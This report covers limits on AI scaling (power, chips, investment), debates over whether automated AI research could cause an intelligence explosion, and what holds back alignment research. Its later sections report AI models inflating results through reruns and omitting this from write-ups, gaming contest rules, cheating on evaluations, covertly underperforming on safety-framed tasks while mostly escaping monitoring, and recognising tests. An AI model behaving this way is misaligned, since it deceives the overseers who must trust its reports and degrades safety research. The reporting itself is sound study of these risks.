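It is still unclear whether the revenue will justify the investment. Alphabet and Meta, two of the world's most profitable companies, are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. Oracle started doing so earlier and doesn't expect to stop until 2028. It plans to reduce its upfront costs by having suppliers finance purchases and customers pay in advance. The Bank of England has warned that heavy borrowing to pay for AI could threaten financial stability if the investments disappoint. If lenders lost confidence, a shortage of money could quickly limit AI progress even if chips and power were available.

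### Epoch AI's four limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
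| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data moves through a model and between chips. In each training step, data has to pass through the model's layers in order and back again before the next step can start. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this stops helping much, so latency limits how much training can be done in a year.

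Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts of power capacity. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or 6 gigawatts. That is half a percent of American generating capacity, but far more than any single factory uses.

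Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW left for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI share and devoted 80% of that to one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

So far the estimates have held up fairly well. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would give 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, which matches Grok 4. The same rate would give about 1.8 × 10^27 by mid-2026, roughly twice the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would now require about 3.8-fold annual growth.

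The power capacity of American AI data centres is also close to what Epoch AI projected. At the projected rate, it would have passed 5 GW in early 2025, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later estimated it at 5 GW. Epoch AI also expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30 to 100% annually, and production has been near the top of that range. The total computing power of chips sold has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If computing power per chip rose by 40% a year, the number of chips grew by about 80% a year.

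Epoch AI had deliberately left aside the question of whether anyone would pay. Developers have so far, but the next few years will be harder. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. If the supply of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year. It would pass $10 trillion a year by 2030, about a third of the present American economy. Training compute has been growing even faster than the supply of chips, so sustaining that growth for long would require even more spending. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI considers it feasible for the trends to continue, but lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons they might not.

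### Training and serving run short of different things

A forecast about "compute" may concern training new models or serving them to users, which have different limits. A training run needs very many chips working together, so a power shortage at one site affects training more than serving. Serving consists of millions of separate requests, which a company can send to whichever data centre has room. It depends heavily on memory, because the chips must read the model's parameters repeatedly while generating a response. Training data and latency between steps limit only training. How much users will pay limits serving, which also produces the revenue that finances the next model.

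Training new models and serving existing ones compete for the same chips. In 2024, Epoch AI guessed that a developer would use about 80% of its compute for training. That share assumes that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, and that this year's training run is four times larger. Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and serving each took about a third of AI's power. If the largest company in the 2030 projection could spare only a third of its capacity for one run, it would have about 3.3 GW instead of the 8 GW that an 80% share would provide, well below the 6 GW the run would need. It might still manage the run by postponing other work for a few months.

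The use of AI models can also expand faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the amount of AI agent work that the world's hardware could support grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. A shortage of chips or power may hold back the largest training runs while the use of existing models continues to grow quickly.

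## What is now said to limit automated AI research and alignment research

Chip factories, power lines and data centres take years to build, but a developer can start using a better training method within weeks. Much of the current debate about AI progress therefore concerns what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of compute stayed roughly fixed. Some researchers expect a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which better software alone compresses years of advances into months. Others expect a shortage of compute, data or human judgement to prevent or slow one.

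*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and the research produces better AI systems that can do still more of it. Chan and his co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, estimate that one developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

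Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked experts and superforecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

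### Whether the loop would speed up or fade

Ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, so a larger research workforce does not guarantee faster progress. Whitfill and Wu express this with an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and φ is below 1 if each percentage improvement gets harder to find as algorithms get better. The return to research effort is r = λ/(1 − φ). In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r.

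Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 1.5, doubling the research effort eventually makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, doubling the effort makes algorithms only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. These estimates come from limited data and a simple model.

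Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop can already sustain itself, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Their calculation has three steps.

1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
3. Each extra index point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the gains to produce equally large gains in the next round.

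They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. The company's best public model gained 16 points between February 2025, when the company introduced its coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

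Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% a point. But the threshold is uncertain too. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the engineers' figure would just exceed it. The gains from each point also seem to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but could soon be out of date.

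### The compute argument

Researchers have to test ideas, and tests use compute. If more thinking can replace experiments, a developer with millions of automated researchers can make rapid progress with the chips it already has. If not, most of those researchers will be waiting for experimental results.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether automating AI research leads to an explosion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, the number of experiments caps research effort. Algorithms could then improve explosively only if φ were above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

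Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, 2.58 for raw compute and about zero for experiments close to full size, are both imprecise. With the larger of their reported errors, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute, and σ could be as high as 0.7 for near-full-size experiments. The low estimate is also weak evidence for a ceiling, because they assumed a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. The number of full-size experiments each company could run therefore never changed in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their ratio of one to three is doubtful too, since Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

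Some researchers have looked to other industries for a value of σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's example of American manufacturing, where σ is estimated at about 0.7. (Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society.) The table shows how much the value of σ matters if compute is fixed and starts with the same weight as labour.

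| σ | Basis | Most that unlimited research labour could multiply research output |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-full-size experiments | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | About 5 |
| 0.9 | Illustration | About 500 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | No limit |

A fivefold gain would still be large. At first, a year's worth of algorithmic progress might take about ten weeks, though progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. AI research is also very different from manufacturing, so 0.7 is little more than a guess.

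The history of the field is hard to reconcile with a very low σ for raw compute. Since AlexNet, the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the research workforce by only three or four. If the two were close to perfect complements, much of the extra compute would have been useless. The compute argument therefore holds only if experiments must grow along with the largest models.

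Compute limits automated AI research less if small experiments can show how large models will behave. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. A fixed ability to extrapolate would raise the limit on progress but not remove it, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep raising it.

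Compute could also limit progress because some algorithms work well only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. In a September 2026 article, Forethought suggested that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's range to 0.6 to 0.95, entirely below 1. Forethought thinks an explosion is likely to overcome the other obstacles, but conceded that this one could "very plausibly" block it. A possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing, and would have looked for different ones if it had been fixed.

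Tasks that AI can't do could limit progress even with plenty of compute. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part AI can't improve becomes the main constraint. But that part may shrink. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI never automates every research task, but better technology keeps reducing the share that only people can do, which keeps raising the ceiling on research output.

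If the compute argument is right, automated researchers will bring only a limited or temporary speed-up while a laboratory's compute stays flat. A long acceleration on flat compute would refute it. Nobody has been able to run this test, because the leading laboratories' compute has been growing several-fold a year, and the argument comes with no date. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They admit this would be expensive and, as a cheaper substitute, propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

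### The data argument

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion. AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed doubts that recording experts at work would solve the problem quickly, because developers would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use a new kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field.

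Forethought replied to arguments like these in a September article. It argues that the amount of data matters less than it seems, because better algorithms need less data for the same result and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It considers two other problems more serious.

- **Running out of human examples to learn from.** Developers now improve their data by collecting the best work of human experts. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer.
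- **Inventing things that nobody has written about.** Today's models understand the transformer well partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it. A new method invented by AI would have no such material, so the next models might be worse at working with it.

Forethought expects both problems to slow every stage of an explosion by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and another month to reach superintelligence. If each stage takes 50% longer, the first lasts six months and the second about six weeks. Progress still accelerates, because the second stage is still much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

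This conclusion depends on the delay being proportional. If each new method were harder to learn than the last, the delays would grow and could cancel out the acceleration. Forethought has no measurements to rule this out. Another objection, from a reader in the comments, is that good judgement about which research to pursue has to be updated as the field changes, so AI may need to learn as efficiently as people before an explosion can begin.

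Models have recently become better at learning from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. If models could do the same with an unfamiliar research method, Reed's argument would be much weaker, but a game gives faster and clearer feedback than most research.

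Reed and Forethought disagree less than they appear to. Reed is mainly worried about whether AI can learn to do AI research at all, and Forethought agrees that a lack of data might significantly delay this. Reed's forecast would be wrong if AI took over a laboratory's research and produced far better systems within a few months. Forethought's would be wrong if a lack of data kept progress from accelerating after full automation. Its factor of two is harder to check because nobody could observe how long the same explosion would have taken with unlimited data.

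### How much time safety work would have

In Forethought's example, superintelligence arrives five months after human-level AI, or seven and a half months after it if the data problems are included. A safety study that took people six months would finish too late in the first case and barely in time in the second. If Reed is right and the process takes, say, three years longer, researchers could do several studies, each building on the last.

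Governments and other institutions would also have less time to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technological change of the past century is compressed into ten years, while people think no faster than before. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

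Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will accelerate safety research as much as the rest of AI research, which would make calendar time matter less. This would require AI systems that can do safety research well and a way for people to tell whether the systems have done it well.

### Tests of AI systems as researchers

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each. The models had to devise an improvement, program it, run experiments and write up the results. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

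On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this and excluding improvements that broke the rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Owen's full report, also called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), gives 2% for Fable 5, which the summary counts as no improvement.

The write-ups were misleading. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Two newer models probably saw the human paper in training but still did not match its result, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

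In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions whose human answers had not yet been published (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A second model failed in similar ways.

These tests are small, covering one training method and two research questions, so they can't show how often AI would succeed across the field. They also used models that newer ones have surpassed. Still, they are some of the best evidence available, because they required AI to carry out whole research projects and compared the results with human work.

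AI does much better when the goal is a single number that a program can measure. In one contest, participants try to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the previous best result, though, as the title indicates, it also exploited loopholes in the rules. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes an AI system that made one piece of code for a protein-prediction program over 15% faster than the best human versions. The code used a similar strategy to the human versions but executed it better. By contrast, people had used original mathematical research to develop a new optimizer, which cut the training time of a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

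Cunningham and Shetty's comparison suggests that AI may quickly find the easy improvements and then slow down. But AI is also improving at tasks that need more judgement. In an Anthropic test of choosing the next step in a research project, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers about half the time. By April 2026 the company's newest model won 64% of the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the overall trend and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that models cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted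 the cheating attempts.

### What alignment research is said to lack

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Claims about what limits it resemble the older claims about AI as a whole, but the field is much smaller and has no agreed measure of progress.

The simplest claim about alignment research is that too few people work on it. In a 2022 profile, the careers organization 80,000 Hours argued that work on catastrophic risks from AI was so neglected, with only about 400 people doing it, that one more person could make an unusually large difference. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the number had grown to about 1,100, of whom about 600 did technical research. These counts show that the field is small, but they don't measure how much faster it would progress with more people.

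For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organizations about hiring needs. The safety teams of the largest AI companies mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly and learn from them. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for "amplifiers", people with enough research experience to manage and mentor others, so the shortage of mentors was worst at these organizations. MATS had an interest in the answers because it supplies such organizations with recruits, but it also used the answers to decide whom to train, which gave it a reason to want them to be accurate.

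In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies. In May 2024 one of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised share. Compute was a constraint for this team, but it is unclear whether 20% would have been enough.

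Researchers outside the companies also need access to the models. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that people who can only send a model questions will miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings or retraining it. Companies sometimes give outsiders more access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Giving a few trusted evaluators access doesn't help most researchers, and approval rules can limit what even those evaluators publish.

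Others think more people and compute would not help much, because alignment research lacks good enough ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment since the early 2000s, announced in January 2024 that it would concentrate on policy and public communication because it considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It based this view mainly on its own experience and its judgement that the field had made little progress on the hardest problems, so people who disagree about which problems are hardest have little reason to accept it.

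The last claim is that the field lacks reliable ways to check its results. Leike argued in 2022 that this problem was manageable because judging research is usually easier than producing it, so people could leave much of the work to AI and review the results. But in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expected AI systems to produce plausible but mistaken alignment research, and laboratories to accept it because they could not detect the mistakes.

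| What is said to be scarce | What the claim predicts | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (80,000 Hours, 2022) | More researchers will speed progress considerably | No date | The field grows severalfold and its results barely improve |
| Mentors (MATS, 2024) | Growing organizations can't use many more junior staff without them | No date | Organizations grow quickly and do good work with few senior staff |
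| Compute (OpenAI, 2023) | A fifth of its compute will be enough to solve the main technical problems | July 2027 | A team gets that share for four years and fails |
| Access (Casper and colleagues, 2024) | Outsiders with only basic access will miss serious flaws | No date | They find as many as people with full access to the same models |
| Ideas (MIRI, 2024) | Alignment research will not succeed in time | Before superintelligent AI | A superintelligent system proves to be safely aligned |
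| Ways to check (Wentworth, 2025) | Laboratories will accept mistaken research from AI | When AI does most alignment research | Reviewers reliably find serious errors in such research |

Only OpenAI named a date, and nobody can now test its claim as stated because the team no longer exists. Researchers could refute MIRI's claim only after the danger had passed. The claims about mentors, access and checking are easier to test, because researchers could compare organizations or run experiments now.

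### Whether checking is the bottleneck

Suppose AI systems produce 100 safety results a month, a third of them are wrong, and a team of people can check 50. Raising output to 1,000 would not increase the number of results the team can rely on, but doubling the team's capacity would double it. Checking would then be the bottleneck, and cheaper AI labour would worsen it. If a program could do the checking, the extra AI labour would be very useful.

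Many problems in AI research are of the easier kind. Developers can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher on a test, and can use the measurement as a reward in training. Some alignment problems are like this too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. But it is harder to score whether a method will keep a much more capable future system honest, because no such system exists to test the method on. Automation may therefore speed up the development of more capable AI more than the research needed to make it safe.

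The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test support this concern. Owen and Bye could judge the two models fairly because they had a known human result to compare with, and even then researchers had to check each model's work by hand. Open alignment problems have no known result to compare with. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly recognized when they were being tested, which makes it harder to verify that a safety method works.

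OpenAI found a more direct problem in November 2026 and described it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI could measure the difference because it had matched tasks with known scores. A safety team using the same model on a new problem might conclude that its idea had failed when the model had done the work badly.

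Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could provide a way to check AI systems without relying on what they report. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting from trying to fully explain how models work to safety research that could produce useful results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were doing better, and the company was already using monitors based on them, though the team said they were not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

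This evidence makes checking more likely to be the bottleneck than a shortage of research labour, at least in laboratories where AI can already do much of the work. It does not prove this, because nobody has measured how much faster alignment research would go if only checking improved. It is also weak evidence about university groups, where a lack of compute or access may still be the bigger limit.

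Laboratories could now measure part of this by planting serious errors in a set of AI-written safety studies, giving the studies to reviewers with and without AI help, and counting how many errors each group found. If reviewers with AI help caught nearly all of them, including errors in arguments that no program can score, Leike's optimism would look justified and Wentworth's prediction would look doubtful. If reviewers with AI help missed many, adding more AI researchers would mostly produce results that nobody could safely use.
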